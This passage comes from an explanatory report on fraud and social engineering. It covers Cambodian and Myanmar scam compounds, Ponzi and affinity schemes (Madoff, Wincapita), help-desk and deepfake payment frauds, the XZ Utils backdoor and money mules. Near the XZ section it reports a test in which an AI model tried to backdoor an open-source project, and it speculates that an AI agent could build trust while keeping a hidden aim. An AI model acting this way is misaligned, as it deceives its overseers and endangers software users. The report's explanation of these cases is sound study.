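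Koorimannil's account is similar. Supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks, and he said they beat him for being bad at scamming people. Photographs show lash marks on his body. He and his best friend slept in one narrow bunk because they were afraid to sleep alone. He paid more than $5,000 to leave and now works in his family's fish business.

Survivors who might face prosecution have a motive to emphasise such treatment, so evidence from the operators' side is useful. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in or around Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border, that ran romance, investment and gambling frauds and posed as police. Its members also used ChatGPT to keep records of workers' debts, fines, loan repayments and pay deductions, and to write advertisements for "chatter" jobs that offered flights, meals and visas. Some conversations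 mentioned escape attempts and apparent detention. OpenAI could not establish what had happened to any particular worker, but the debts and fines match what survivors describe.

Not everyone in a compound is there by force. AP estimated that 100,000 people worked in Cambodia's scam centres. It found that some had known the work was illegal when they signed up, while traffickers had lured many others with promises of well-paid jobs. No survey has established how many belong to each group. The interviews by Gressel and colleagues can't provide those numbers either, because the researchers' contacts led them mostly to survivors.

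Coercion also has costs beyond wages, including guards, dormitories, recruiters and protection from local officials or militias. Supervision is another cost, and CloudSeven gives managers screenshots of workers' desktops and AI-written reports on their behaviour. Gressel and colleagues expect raids to raise these costs until software is cheaper than coerced labour.

### Raids up to December 2026

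The raids have been extensive. In October 2025 Myanmar's military government began demolishing KK Park, a large compound near the Thai border that an armed militia had protected, according to US and European sanctions notices. The scammers scattered, and some mobile devices that had been in the compound just before the demolition turned up in January 2026 at a new site near Hpakalu, AP reports, citing location data obtained by the anti-trafficking group International Justice Mission. Satellite images show 25 compounds in Myanmar that have appeared or grown substantially since the demolition.

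Cambodia also acted against people higher up, extraditing Chen Zhi, founder of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, to China after US prosecutors indicted him in late 2025 over a huge cryptocurrency fraud. The Straits Times' *Cambodia revokes 18 Prince-linked casino licences as scam crackdown rolls on* reports that, by the government's count, Cambodia took action at 972 locations, charged and detained 5,032 suspects, and sent 23,760 foreigners home between July 2025 and October 2026.

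These totals may be unreliable. Báo Gia Lai's *Campuchia triệt phá 86 ổ lừa đảo trực tuyến* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper report, quotes the same Cambodian minister saying that 5,778 people had been charged and detained by the end of September, more than the total he gave for a month later. It also reports that 86 large centres were closed, so most of the 972 locations must have been small. The independent monitoring group CyberScamMonitor had confirmed 182 scam sites in the country and had evidence of about 300. An official claimed in September that the large compounds were gone, but the government had not published a full list of the places it had raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026).

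Foreigners sent home and suspects in detention total fewer than 29,000, while AP estimated that there were 100,000 workers. The crackdown put tens of thousands of former workers on the streets, and hundreds were still stranded in November 2026. Official figures do not show how many of the remaining workers found work in another scam. Critics told AP that the government had not acted against the politicians and business families behind the industry. The government has brought four cases against 15 officials and law-enforcement staff suspected of helping the scammers.

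Cambodian officials warn that the gangs are moving into rented houses, flats, guest houses and cafés. This might favour automation, since a gang in a flat can't hold hundreds of captives, but so far there is evidence only of smaller teams, not of frauds run without people. The Thaiger's *Myanmar arrests 26 Thais over alleged illegal gambling work* describes a raid on 27 November in Tachileik, on the Thai border, where soldiers found nine people with 11 computers in a house. They had started work a week earlier, posing as women online to obtain intimate pictures for blackmail. They earned an 18% commission and no salary, and had to ask a supervisor for the payment code when a victim agreed to pay.

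## What court records show about Ponzi schemes and affinity fraud

The organiser of a Ponzi scheme does better if his victims stay content for years, whereas scam compounds try to take everything a victim has within weeks or months. He claims to invest their money, but he pays earlier investors with later investors' money and sends everyone statements showing false profits. Anyone who asks for money gets it, so each payment works as a convincer. These schemes often end in prosecution, and the court files record dates, sums and numbers of victims that con men can't reliably remember.

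### Why the cash lasts

Suppose an organiser raises $1 million. He steals nothing, invests nothing and finds no new investors, but he credits everyone with a 10% profit each year. After a year, the statements add up to $1.1 million. If investors withdraw 5% of their balances each year, he first pays out $55,000, and they still believe they own $1,045,000. Each year's withdrawals are then 4.5% larger than the last, and the money runs out after nearly 14 years. If investors withdraw 20% a year, the money lasts about six years, and if they withdraw 50%, it runs out in the third year.

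The organiser has to pay out invented profits only when investors withdraw them. After 13 years of 5% annual withdrawals, investors who put in $1 million think they have $1.77 million, but the bank account holds about $56,000. The organiser has still paid every request in full. Theft makes less difference than withdrawals do. If he had taken 13% of the original $1 million on the first day, the rest would still have lasted about 12 years.

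New investors keep a Ponzi scheme running, but they also add to what it owes. The organiser therefore needs people who trust him enough both to join and to leave their money with him.

### Madoff's steady returns

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, ran the largest Ponzi scheme on record until his arrest on 11 December 2008. In its criminal charges, the U.S. Department of Justice (2009) said the fraud had run since at least the 1980s. PBS (2009) reported that Madoff told the judge it began in the early 1990s in response to a recession. Even by his account, it lasted more than 15 years. In a plea statement published by CBS News, he said he had kept clients' money in a bank account and used it to pay those who asked for their profits or principal.

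Madoff's reported returns were only slightly better than the stock market's, so they did not look like the offers to double your money that investors learn to avoid. They were suspicious because they hardly varied. He said he bought shares in large companies and used options (contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price) to limit his losses. Other professionals knew the strategy but could not get the same results. But a client who saw steady gains in good and bad years had little reason to withdraw money.

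Madoff also appeared not to want new clients. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), he pretended to be too successful to bother with marketing, while people who found investors for him collected several hundred million dollars in fees over the decades. The SEC sued one firm that brought him clients, Cohmad Securities, and alleged that Madoff had banned written marketing and turned away people who worked in finance because they asked too many questions. InvestmentNews' *Judge says Madoff snookered Cohmad Securities, tosses SEC suit* reports that a judge dismissed the case. The SEC amended its complaint, and in November 2010 Cohmad and three individuals consented to court orders against future violations. Those orders do not establish that they knew about the fraud, so some of Madoff's best salespeople may have believed what they told investors.

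Much of the money came through feeder funds, which collected it from their own investors and passed it to Madoff. SEC staff found that the largest of these, Fairfield Greenwich Group, had not adequately told its investors that Madoff was advising on their money, and had described his firm as only the broker carrying out trades. An investor could check Fairfield carefully and still know little about Madoff, who held the money.

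### Why the regulator missed it

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between 1992 and 2008. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), given to the Senate by the SEC's Inspector General, describes what happened to them. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, sent the most detailed complaint in versions dated 2000, 2001 and 2005. In the 2005 version, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". He told Congress that he had worked out in four hours that Madoff was a fraud (The Washington Times, 2009).

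One of his arguments was that too few options changed hands on the exchanges for Madoff to be making his claimed trades there. Employees of another firm had reached the same conclusion in internal emails, which SEC examiners found in 2004. The employees also could not think of anyone who would take the other side of such large trades privately.

The SEC conducted three examinations and two investigations of Madoff but never confirmed with an independent party that his trades had taken place. In 1992, examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, a central record-keeper for share ownership, but got them from Madoff instead. Two SEC offices later examined him at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of the teams. One team drafted a letter asking an industry body for trading data but never sent it because the reply would take too long to review.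 The other office asked a financial institution about Madoff's trades and learned that his account showed no activity for the period, but did not follow up. In the investigation prompted by Markopolos's 2005 complaint, staff learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, but took no further steps.

Kotz found no evidence that bribery or personal ties had influenced the staff. He described inexperienced teams who accepted implausible answers and concentrated on a different offence, trading ahead of customers' orders. According to a later SEC audit, one team also feared legal liability if it contacted the feeder funds.

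Kotz knew in hindsight which complaints had been right, and he didn't say in his testimony how many equally confident complaints the SEC received about honest firms. But he thought a simple check, asking the depository directly, would very probably have exposed the fraud in 1992.

The failed examinations also helped Madoff. When potential investors hesitated, he told them the SEC had examined his business. They reasonably took this to mean that an agency with legal powers had found nothing wrong.

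### How long most schemes last

Few Ponzi schemes last as long or raise as much as Madoff's. *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) examined 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The researchers searched the agency's website for Ponzi and pyramid schemes, combined filings about the same case and recorded what the SEC had alleged. The median scheme lasted 3.1 years, raised $14.7 million and had 150 investors. A quarter lasted less than 1.8 years and another quarter more than five.

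If a scheme faced the same risk of ending every week, a median of 3.1 years would mean a weekly risk of about 0.4%, less than a tenth of the lower rate assumed earlier for Daniel's fraud. The real risk probably varies, since many schemes ended during the financial crisis, including 20 in the last quarter of 2009. Investors needed their savings back, as in the 20% example above, and regulators tend to get larger enforcement budgets after a crash.

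Deason and colleagues also looked for ties between organisers and victims. Court filings and press releases mentioned family or friends in 10.6% of the schemes, a shared religion in 10.4%, a shared ethnic background in 7.2% and clients of a legitimate business in 1.0%. At most 29.2% of schemes therefore had a recorded tie of this kind, and fewer if some had more than one. The paper's larger figure of 46% includes schemes aimed at the elderly. It also seems to count some schemes twice, because it equals the sum of the categories even though nearly 10% of schemes fell into at least two. The true share with ties could be higher than the recorded share, because the SEC had no duty to mention every tie.

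Schemes with such ties lasted longer, after allowing for other recorded differences. Those advertised through mass media were about 40% shorter, perhaps because regulators and journalists also saw the advertisements. Group ties did not clearly predict how much money a scheme raised, but schemes that paid recruiters raised about 60% more. The factors in the study explained only about 13% of the variation in duration and less than 2% of the variation in money raised, so the data leave out most of what makes a scheme succeed.

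### How affinity fraud works

Affinity fraud spreads through the trust within a church, ethnic community, profession or other group. The organiser belongs to the group or, as the researcher Marie Springer points out, may only claim some connection with it. Suppose he first persuades a respected member of a congregation, such as its treasurer, to invest, and pays her a profit on time. She tells the others, who know she is careful and assume she has checked. Most of them don't ask for audited accounts, because asking would seem to question her judgement or honesty, and they would have to face her again on Sunday.

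The treasurer believes what she is saying. Similarly, if Ruth had withdrawn her £340 and recommended the trading site to two friends on the astronomy forum, she would have been recruiting for Daniel without pay, and her friends could have looked for signs of lying and found none.

*How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?* (Rantala, 2019) traces this process through Wincapita, a Finnish scheme that ran from 2003 to 2008. Its organiser, Hannu Kailajärvi, claimed to make money first from sports betting and then from currency trading. People could join only if someone who knew them personally invited them, and the rules banned public advertising. More than 10,000 people, about 0.2% of Finland's population, joined and put in over €100 million.

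Rantala worked from more than 53,000 pages of police documents. The police had asked investors who invited them and whom they had invited, so he could trace the scheme from person to person. In a 2016 draft, he reports that only 25% of investors recruited anyone. Half of these recruiters brought in no more than two people, but one brought in 120. To test the effect of the well-connected members, he simulated a network with the same number of investors and recruiters and the same average number of recruits, but with the recruits spread more evenly. The real scheme could reach everyone in 15 steps, while the simulated one needed 161 on average.

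Investors had to leave their money in for six months, and the typical recruit joined seven months after the person who invited them, so recruiters usually had a profit to show. Recruiters also received €200 of credit for each new member and 20% of that member's supposed profits. Despite this incentive, most of them seem to have believed in the scheme. *Keeping Up with the Ponzis* (Rantala, 2017) found that people who invited others invested more themselves, and that people put in more when their inviter was older, better educated or better paid than they were. The effect of income was strongest when the inviter earned only slightly more than the recruit, which suggests that people were partly trying to keep up with someone like themselves.

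In September 2007, a television journalist suggested that Wincapita might be a Ponzi scheme. Many investors later told police that the report had strengthened their faith, because when the authorities did nothing, they concluded that the club must be legitimate. Madoff's clients had drawn the same conclusion from the SEC's examinations. About 26% of Wincapita's investors joined in 2008, in the weeks before Kailajärvi shut the website in early March and fled. None of them had been members long enough to withdraw anything.

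The harm from Wincapita went beyond the stolen money. *Household Responses to Phantom Riches* (Knüpfer, Rantala and colleagues, 2023) uses official records to compare investors' earnings before and after they joined, and finds a 6% loss of income from work. Earnings fell first when people joined, perhaps because they thought they were rich and worked less, and again when the scheme collapsed. Over the long run, investors lost about twice as much income as they had lost in the scheme itself. Police interviews also record divorces, suicides and broken relationships between members and the people who had invited them. Some investors still refused to accept that the scheme had been a fraud.

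### Schemes that never reach court

The typical duration of 3.1 years describes only Ponzi schemes that the SEC found and chose to prosecute, and nobody knows how many others escape notice. The data leave out schemes that were still running in 2012, such as one that began in 2005, which lowers the figure. They also leave out schemes that collapsed within a few months and were too small to interest a federal agency, which raises it.

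The records may also depend on where regulators look. In the main comparison of US states by Deason and colleagues, states with an SEC office had more than four times as many prosecuted schemes as otherwise similar states. Fraudsters may prefer the financial centres where the SEC puts its offices, but the agency may also find more fraud near those offices. Utah had the most schemes per person of any state. Deason and colleagues link this to the large share of its people who belong to one church, but the rate is based on only 16 cases.

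Court files contain almost nothing about people who refused to invest. The Finnish police did not record who had declined an invitation to join Wincapita, so even this unusually complete file does not show what share of invited people invested. The investors the police questioned had a reason to understate their gains, because Finnish law allows the state to confiscate criminal profits even from people who acted in good faith.

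A scheme may also escape attention because its victims get their money back. The SEC's 1992 case began with a suspected Ponzi scheme run by an associate of Madoff's. The agency made sure that all the associate's customers were repaid but did not ask whether Madoff had used other clients' money to repay them.

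## Incident reports on deceived help desks, finance staff and software maintainers

Someone who wants an organisation's money or data often needs only one staff member to do an ordinary part of the job for the wrong person. He doesn't have to befriend staff for months or promise them a profit. Social engineering means getting into an organisation or system by deceiving its people. It depends on a pretext, the invented identity and reason that make a request look legitimate. The evidence comes from lawsuits, company disclosures, police statements and, for one software project, a public archive of emails.

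### How a pretext works

A company's IT help desk helps people who can't prove who they are in the usual way because they have forgotten a password or lost a phone, so an impostor who can't log in looks like any other caller. Suppose a desk takes 2,000 such calls a month and one comes from an impostor. An agent who helps every caller makes only one mistake, and managers see short calls and satisfied staff. To stop the impostor by asking every caller for more proof, the agent would have to delay 1,999 genuine employees, and might never learn that the extra checks had worked.

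Finance departments and software projects have similar weak points. Companies keep planned acquisitions secret, so a clerk who receives a confidential payment order and a non-disclosure agreement sees nothing unusual for an acquisition. Volunteer software projects give more rights to people who do more work. In each setting, the attacker looks for a procedure that would get him what he wants, then invents a person entitled to use it.

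The con men Maurer described needed a victim willing to profit dishonestly. A help-desk agent or clerk gains nothing by agreeing to an impostor's request, but reluctance to obstruct a colleague or boss is enough to make them comply.

### Help desks

The most detailed public account of such a call comes from a lawsuit that Clorox, an American maker of bleach and other household products, filed in July 2025 against Cognizant, the contractor that had run its service desk since 2013. Cognizant disputes the allegations. According to *After $380M hack, Clorox sues its “service desk” vendor*, an employee without a password was supposed to use an internal tool to prove his identity and reset the password himself. If that failed, the agent had to ask for his manager's name and his username in the tool. After a reset, both the employee and the manager would get an email.

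Clorox says an agent skipped all this on 11 August 2023. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes one of the complaint's three partial transcripts, in which the caller said, "I don't have a password, so I can't connect," and the agent offered to provide one. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) adds that agents allegedly also reset the second login check and changed the phone numbers that received login codes.

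Companies require a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone, so that a stolen password is useless by itself. This protection depends on a thief having to get the password and the phone in different ways. If the same help desk can replace both, a thief can get everything he needs by talking to its staff.

Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, which it had reasonably performed. Cyber Daily's *Cognizant calls Clorox’s cyber team ‘inept’, accuses it of shifting blame* (2025) reports that Cognizant also criticized Clorox's own security staff. Both companies may be partly right, since a password given away over the phone explains how the intruders got in, but not why they could then do damage that Clorox puts at $380 million. Clorox chose the transcripts in its complaint, and they don't show how often the help desk's agents turned impostors away.

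Marks and Spencer (M&S), the British retailer, has said less about how intruders entered its systems on 17 April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that they used "sophisticated impersonation" of a third-party user and that the company detected them two days later, according to Claims Journal (2025). The attack kept M&S from taking online orders for more than six weeks. M&S estimated that it would lose about £300 million in profit and hoped to recover up to half of that, according to TheIndustry.fashion's *M&S cyber attackers may have worked with Asia-based DragonForce, MPs hear* (2025).

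The Grocer reports Norman as saying that an attacker "only has to be lucky once" among 50,000 possible targets. If attackers could try all 50,000 and each target had a 1 in 10,000 chance of complying, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one would comply. In practice, someone would probably report the attackers long before they had tried everyone. Still, an intruder who can use anyone's account may succeed with a compliance rate far too low for a romance fraudster.

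The casino company MGM Resorts suffered a similar intrusion in September 2023. News reports at the time said the attackers had phoned its help desk. Cybersecurity Dive, drawing on MGM's disclosures, describes a social-engineering attack that disrupted casino operations and card payments. According to Palmeri (2023), MGM restored its systems by the end of the month and expected a $100 million reduction in profit, plus less than $10 million in consulting and legal fees. TechTarget's *MGM faces $100M loss from ransomware attack* reports that Okta, which sells login software, said MGM was one of many customers caught up in the same social-engineering campaign. At about the same time, intruders got into the rival casino company Caesars by deceiving an outside IT support firm.

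An outside firm or user played a part in the Clorox, M&S and Caesars cases. An agent who answers calls for a company he has never visited can't recognise an employee's voice, so he relies entirely on the questions in the procedure. Descriptions of the callers' skill may be slanted, because a company explaining a breach to shareholders and MPs has a reason to call the deception sophisticated, and one suing its contractor has a reason to make it sound very easy.

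### Business email compromise

In business email compromise, a fraudster uses a forged or hijacked message to get staff to redirect a payment. In an invented but typical example, a fraudster has obtained the password to a sales clerk's mailbox at a roof tile supplier. For three weeks he only reads the emails. He learns that a builder owes the supplier £180,000, due on the 30th, that Priya in the builder's accounts department will make the payment, and how the clerk normally writes to her.

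He waits until two days before the due date, when the clerk is on holiday. Then he replies in the existing email thread, attaches the genuine invoice and says the firm has changed banks. Priya pays the correct amount on the due date for tiles the builder has received. Neither company notices the fraud until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, and by then the money has passed through several accounts.

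Everything in the message is true except the account number. The fraudster has copied a real transaction, so advice to look for spelling mistakes or odd requests is little help to Priya. She could catch him by calling the supplier on a number from an old contract rather than the one in the email, which he would answer.

Criminal cases show the scale of these operations better than they show the deception. American courts convicted 25 defendants in one $215 million scheme that targeted 1,000 victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Another ring stole more than $38 million in a fraud that began by August 2022. The department's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants* shows that two of the four people sentenced had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money. Bank accounts leave records, so investigators probably find the people who move the money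 more easily than those who read the emails.

### Arup's video call

In a second form of the fraud, the scammer poses as the victim's boss. In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in London. He was suspicious until he joined a video conference and saw the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Gangcuangco, in *Deepfake video conference sees criminals escape with HK$200 million*, quotes a police officer saying that everyone the employee saw on the call was fake. The fraudsters had used deepfakes, which are artificial images or voices that imitate real people.

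Over about a week he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts, according to the South China Morning Post. Dezeen reports that he discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January, roughly two weeks after the first message.

The employee was right to doubt the message, and a few years earlier, seeing the officer's face would have been a good test. But the fraudsters had arranged the meeting, so they controlled the test as well as the request. Norfleet's exchange had the same flaw. The fraud ended once the employee contacted headquarters himself, but apparently nothing in the payment process had required him to do so before the first transfer.

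### Deepfake cases in 2025 and 2026

American prosecutors have since described a more organised version. An indictment unsealed in New York on 5 November 2026 accuses Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit of taking about $129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*, prosecutors allege that the group identified accounting employees who could approve large transfers, then posed as the chief executive and messaged them through an electronic signature service. The messages allegedly described a confidential deal and asked the employee to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The group also allegedly used AI to imitate the executive's voice, and sometimes his face, in a phone or video call.

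The false executive referred the employee to a lawyer at an international firm. Another member of the group played the lawyer, usually under the name of someone who worked there, and told the employee where to send the money. The two supported each other's stories, as the roper and the insideman did in the big con. Help Net Security's *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses* (2026) reports that Soall kept a handwritten script for the lawyer's part, with lines to stop victims from discussing the calls with colleagues. The non-disclosure agreement served the same purpose while looking like good legal practice.

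Prosecutors say the group targeted thousands of businesses, which allows a rough guess at its success rate. The six thefts they describe average about $5.3 million. If the others were of similar size, the $129 million total would mean about 24 thefts, or 1.2% of 2,000 businesses. But prosecutors may have picked out the larger losses. If the average was only $1 million, there were about 129 thefts, or 6.5% of 2,000. The share would be lower if the group approached more than 2,000 businesses. Nobody has published how many of them answered.

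The chairman of an Italian private bank was deceived by a similar impersonation of a boss and a lawyer in February 2026. Gulf News' *Fake executives, cloned voice*, relying on a Reuters report with unnamed sources, says that Paolo Molesini of Fideuram received a WhatsApp message apparently from the chief executive of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo. A caller using the cloned voice of a senior lawyer then confirmed the request. Molesini asked the finance department to make the transfers, and about €95 million went abroad, mainly to China and Hong Kong. The bank noticed irregularities, and authorities in three countries helped recover roughly €53 million. Another €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Molesini is not under investigation. He resigned in March, citing personal reasons.

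Scams using cloned voices have also failed. In 2025 someone used a clone of the chief executive's voice to phone an employee of Truecaller, a Swedish company that identifies unknown callers. The employee checked and paid nothing, according to Dagens PS's *AI-klonad röst fick banken att skicka 95 miljoner euro*. The same year, the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million after a call in the voice of an Italian minister, though he later got it back.

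ITWeb's *How to protect your business and people against impersonation attacks* uses a South African case to show that fraudsters can succeed through chat without a synthetic voice. An employee of the retailer The Foschini Group helped to transfer R22 million to people who had posed as the chief financial officer in WhatsApp messages. A fake lawyer also phoned her and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement. The New York group allegedly used AI to tell nearly the same story, so it is hard to say how much of its money came from the deepfakes.

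### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

The XZ Utils attackers had nobody useful to impersonate. XZ Utils is a free set of compression tools that many versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin, who co-designed its file format in the 2000s, maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the attack from public emails and the project's change history.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement. Tan then sent more, which Cox considers fine even in retrospect. Collin accepted the first one in February 2022, and Tan also helped him in private.

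In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining that one of Tan's changes was still pending, although Collin had already accepted four others. A month later "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of the software. Collin apologised for being slow and said Tan might take on a bigger role. Kumar then wrote that nothing would progress without a new maintainer and that Collin had lost interest. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do, and reminded everyone that he wasn't paid. Ens offered sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. Kumar publicly asked Tan why he couldn't add his changes himself.

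On 29 June, after only seven emails from Kumar and Ens over two months, Collin wrote that Tan was practically a co-maintainer already. The journalist Brian Krebs noticed that Kumar's and Ens's email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks both were probably fake identities created to push Collin into giving Tan more control.

Messages from the fake accounts put pressure on Collin, so Tan could remain pleasant and useful. The messages also drew on a real problem, since Collin needed help and had said so. Gangs running the big store con hired crowds of false customers for much the same reason, though at greater expense than two email accounts, which cost almost nothing.

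By the end of December 2022, 14 months after his first contribution, Tan could change the code directly. He published his first release in March 2023 and arranged for Google's automated bug-testing service to send its reports to him. In June 2023, someone using the name "Hans Jansen" contributed a change that later helped the attack. In January 2024, Tan moved the project's website to a service where he controlled it.

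On 23 February 2024 Tan added a backdoor disguised as test data, which nobody would expect to be able to read. On some Linux systems it would have let its owner run commands on a server without logging in. He then urged people who assemble Linux systems to adopt the new version. When tests at Red Hat, a Linux company, began to show errors, he published a misleading fix. A day later he removed the real cause, claiming he had only made the test files easier to reproduce. In March Jansen reappeared to ask Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to update, and more unknown accounts supported him.

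Debian updated on 27 March. The next day the engineer Andres Freund privately reported the backdoor, then announced it publicly on 29 March. He had been looking into unusually slow logins and had no reason to suspect Tan. The compromised software had been in test and development versions of Debian and Fedora for about a month, but had not reached the stable versions that most servers run.

As a co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone else's approval, as The Intercept (2024) explains. Requiring that approval might have stopped him. Nobody has publicly established who he was, or whether he was one person.

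### Software maintainers in 2026

The closest parallels in 2026 are less well documented. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, says his team has seen other projects receive harmful changes while coordinated fake accounts praised the changes in the comments. Techzine's *Why open source faces its biggest security threat in 2026* reports his remarks but does not name the projects. Robinson argues that language models make convincing fake contributors much easier to create, while checking whether someone is real takes maintainers at least as much work as before.

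The better-documented attacks of 2026 were quicker. North Korean hackers spent weeks cultivating a maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. They impersonated a company, invited him to a fake Slack workspace and staged a Microsoft Teams call during which he installed malware he thought was an update. Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* (2026) reports that they then put malware into packages with more than 100 million downloads a week.

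The same campaign targeted many other maintainers. Pelle Wessman, who works on the testing tool Mocha, downloaded a virus from a fake video platform, and Matteo Collina nearly fell for a Slack message. In September, *Rust Team Members and Popular Crate Owners Targeted via Video Calls* (Kovacs, 2026) described a warning from the Rust programming language's security team about fake video calls that used similar methods. It was unclear whether the same people were responsible.

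### How much patience each attack needed

At Clorox, the caller allegedly needed only a few phone conversations. The Arup fraud lasted about two weeks, the Axios attack took weeks, and Tan added the backdoor nearly 28 months after his first contribution. These figures leave out preparation the victims didn't see, such as learning employees' names or reading their email.

Most of the variation in how long these attacks took comes from where the attacker got his authority. An impostor relies on trust that someone else has already earned, and he has to hurry because the person he is impersonating, such as a chief executive, may call. The Axios attackers needed longer because they were strangers who had to pass as a plausible company, but they needed only enough trust to get their target to install one program. Tan wanted lasting rights of his own, which the project gave only to people with a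 record of good work, so he had to build one.

Tan risked less by being patient than Daniel did, because a careful reviewer of Tan's early contributions would have found honest improvements. His risk of discovery rose sharply only when he published the backdoor, and it stayed high for 33 days.

An AI agent employed inside a company would be in a position more like Tan's than a false chief executive's. Its job is already to do useful work, so it could build a good record without extra effort. The comparison applies only to an agent that keeps a hidden aim for months, and we can't learn from a human case whether one would. In the test mentioned earlier, Mythos 5 kept up its attempt on a software project for just 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

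Tan's success is also weak evidence of how often a particular person gives way. The attackers may have looked at a hundred other projects before choosing Collin because he was visibly tired and alone. They may also have run several identities elsewhere that failed. If so, they could drop unpromising targets, as Daniel could.

### Which checks stopped an attempt

In October 2024, the false chief executive and the false lawyer in the New York case persuaded an employee of a large investment bank to authorise a payment of about $2.85 million. The bank's back office stopped the payment before the money left, which was the clearest success in the case. The employee had spent time under the fraudsters' influence and the back-office staff apparently had not, and that difference is the main reason to require two approvers.

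Involving a second person helps only if that person judges the request independently. At Fideuram, at least two people took part because the chairman gave the order and the finance department carried it out, but the department had good reason to treat the chairman's word as proof. The false lawyers exploited the same weakness. Their victims counted the executive and the lawyer as two separate sources, although both belonged to the gang.

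Calling back works when the person checking the request picks the number. Swedish banks recommend this along with double sign-off, according to Dagens PS. After the Axios attack, Robinson likewise advised software developers to confirm unusual requests through a separate channel they already know. A help desk could phone the employee's manager. The email to the manager that Clorox's procedure required after a reset was weaker protection, because the intruder could already be inside when the manager read it, but it could still have shortened the intrusion.

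None of these measures would have done much against Tan before he had commit rights, the power to change the code directly. He wasn't impersonating anyone, so Collin had no real person to call to check his identity. Requiring someone else to approve each change would have made the backdoor harder to add, though Collin was tired and short of time and might have missed it. A tiny error in one of Tan's later changes disabled a security feature, and the records list Collin as the person who added that change. Cox thinks Collin probably missed the error.

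### What selective disclosure hides

Organisations tell the public about these attacks mainly when they have little choice. M&S could hardly hide six weeks without online orders, but Norman refused to say whether it had paid a ransom. According to Computer Weekly, he also called for a law requiring companies to report serious attacks. Hong Kong police described the Arup fraud in February 2024 without naming the firm, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim. The press learned of the Fideuram transfers from unnamed sources about seven months after they began. Clorox's transcripts became public only because the company sued, almost two years after the call.

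The six thefts that the New York prosecutors describe add up to about $32 million, so roughly three-quarters of the alleged $129 million came from businesses they have not described. Failed attempts are even harder to count. Help Net Security reports that in a survey by the research firm Gartner, 41% of corporate security chiefs reported at least one incident in the past year involving a deepfake on an employee's audio call. That is far more than the few public cases, but an incident could be anything from a call that the employee cut short to a large theft.

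Open-source projects keep much more of their history in public, which is why Cox could date the pressure on Collin to the day. But Collin wrote that Tan had been helping him a lot "off-list", and the public archive and Cox's timeline don't include those private messages, in which Tan presumably won much of his trust.

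## Case files on money mules and bribed insiders

The fraudster who redirected Priya's £180,000 still has to collect it. If the money goes into his own account, the police can trace him from the account number he gave her. He needs an account in someone else's name, which he can get from a money mule, a person who moves stolen money for others, knowingly or not. According to OCCRP's *Thousands Arrested in Global Crackdown on Money Mules* (2022), mules either carry the money or let it pass through their bank accounts for a commission.

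Suppose he splits the £180,000 among twelve mules, because a deposit that large would look odd in a student's account. Each receives £15,000, keeps 5% and sends on the rest, so the mules cost him £9,000. Finding enough mules may be harder than paying them. A gang with 1,000 stolen bank passwords but only twenty mules can't empty all 1,000 accounts.

Fraudsters also need accomplices to receive parcels, show up in person or look inside a company's records. An AI system would need people for the same jobs, since it has no body or bank account of its own.

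### How much accomplices know

Some accomplices are unwitting and believe an innocent explanation. Others notice that something is wrong but avoid asking about it, which lawyers call wilful blindness. Complicit accomplices know they are taking part in a crime and usually do it for money, though many trafficked workers in scam compounds are forced to.

An organiser recruits each kind of helper differently. Unwitting helpers need a believable story, such as a job or a relationship. Those who avoid asking questions will accept a weak story as long as the pay is regular, and complicit helpers need only a good enough offer.

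A romance victim can become a mule without knowing it. Say Daniel tells Ruth, in their second month, that a customer owes him £6,000 for a telescope but his bank has blocked his account while he is abroad. He asks if the customer can pay her instead and if she will pass the money on. Ruth isn't risking her own savings, so she agrees more easily than she would to a loan. The money arrives as he said it would, and she forwards it, but it came from another victim, who thinks he is paying a tax on his investments.

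Ruth has no reason to feel cheated, and Daniel has learnt that she will use her bank account on his instructions. If three more customers pay her for telescopes, each under a different name, she may start to wonder. If she then decides not to ask, she has become wilfully blind, although Daniel's request hasn't changed.

### What police and banks count

Europol, the EU's police agency, supports a recurring operation called the European Money Mule Action. The 2023 operation identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters and led to 1,013 arrests, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. The 2021 operation identified 18,351 mules and 324 recruiters (European Banking Federation, 2021), or about 57 mules for each recruiter, compared with 23 in 2023. The number of mules in Europe probably didn't fall by 40% in two years, so these totals reflect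 what the police looked for more than how common muling is.

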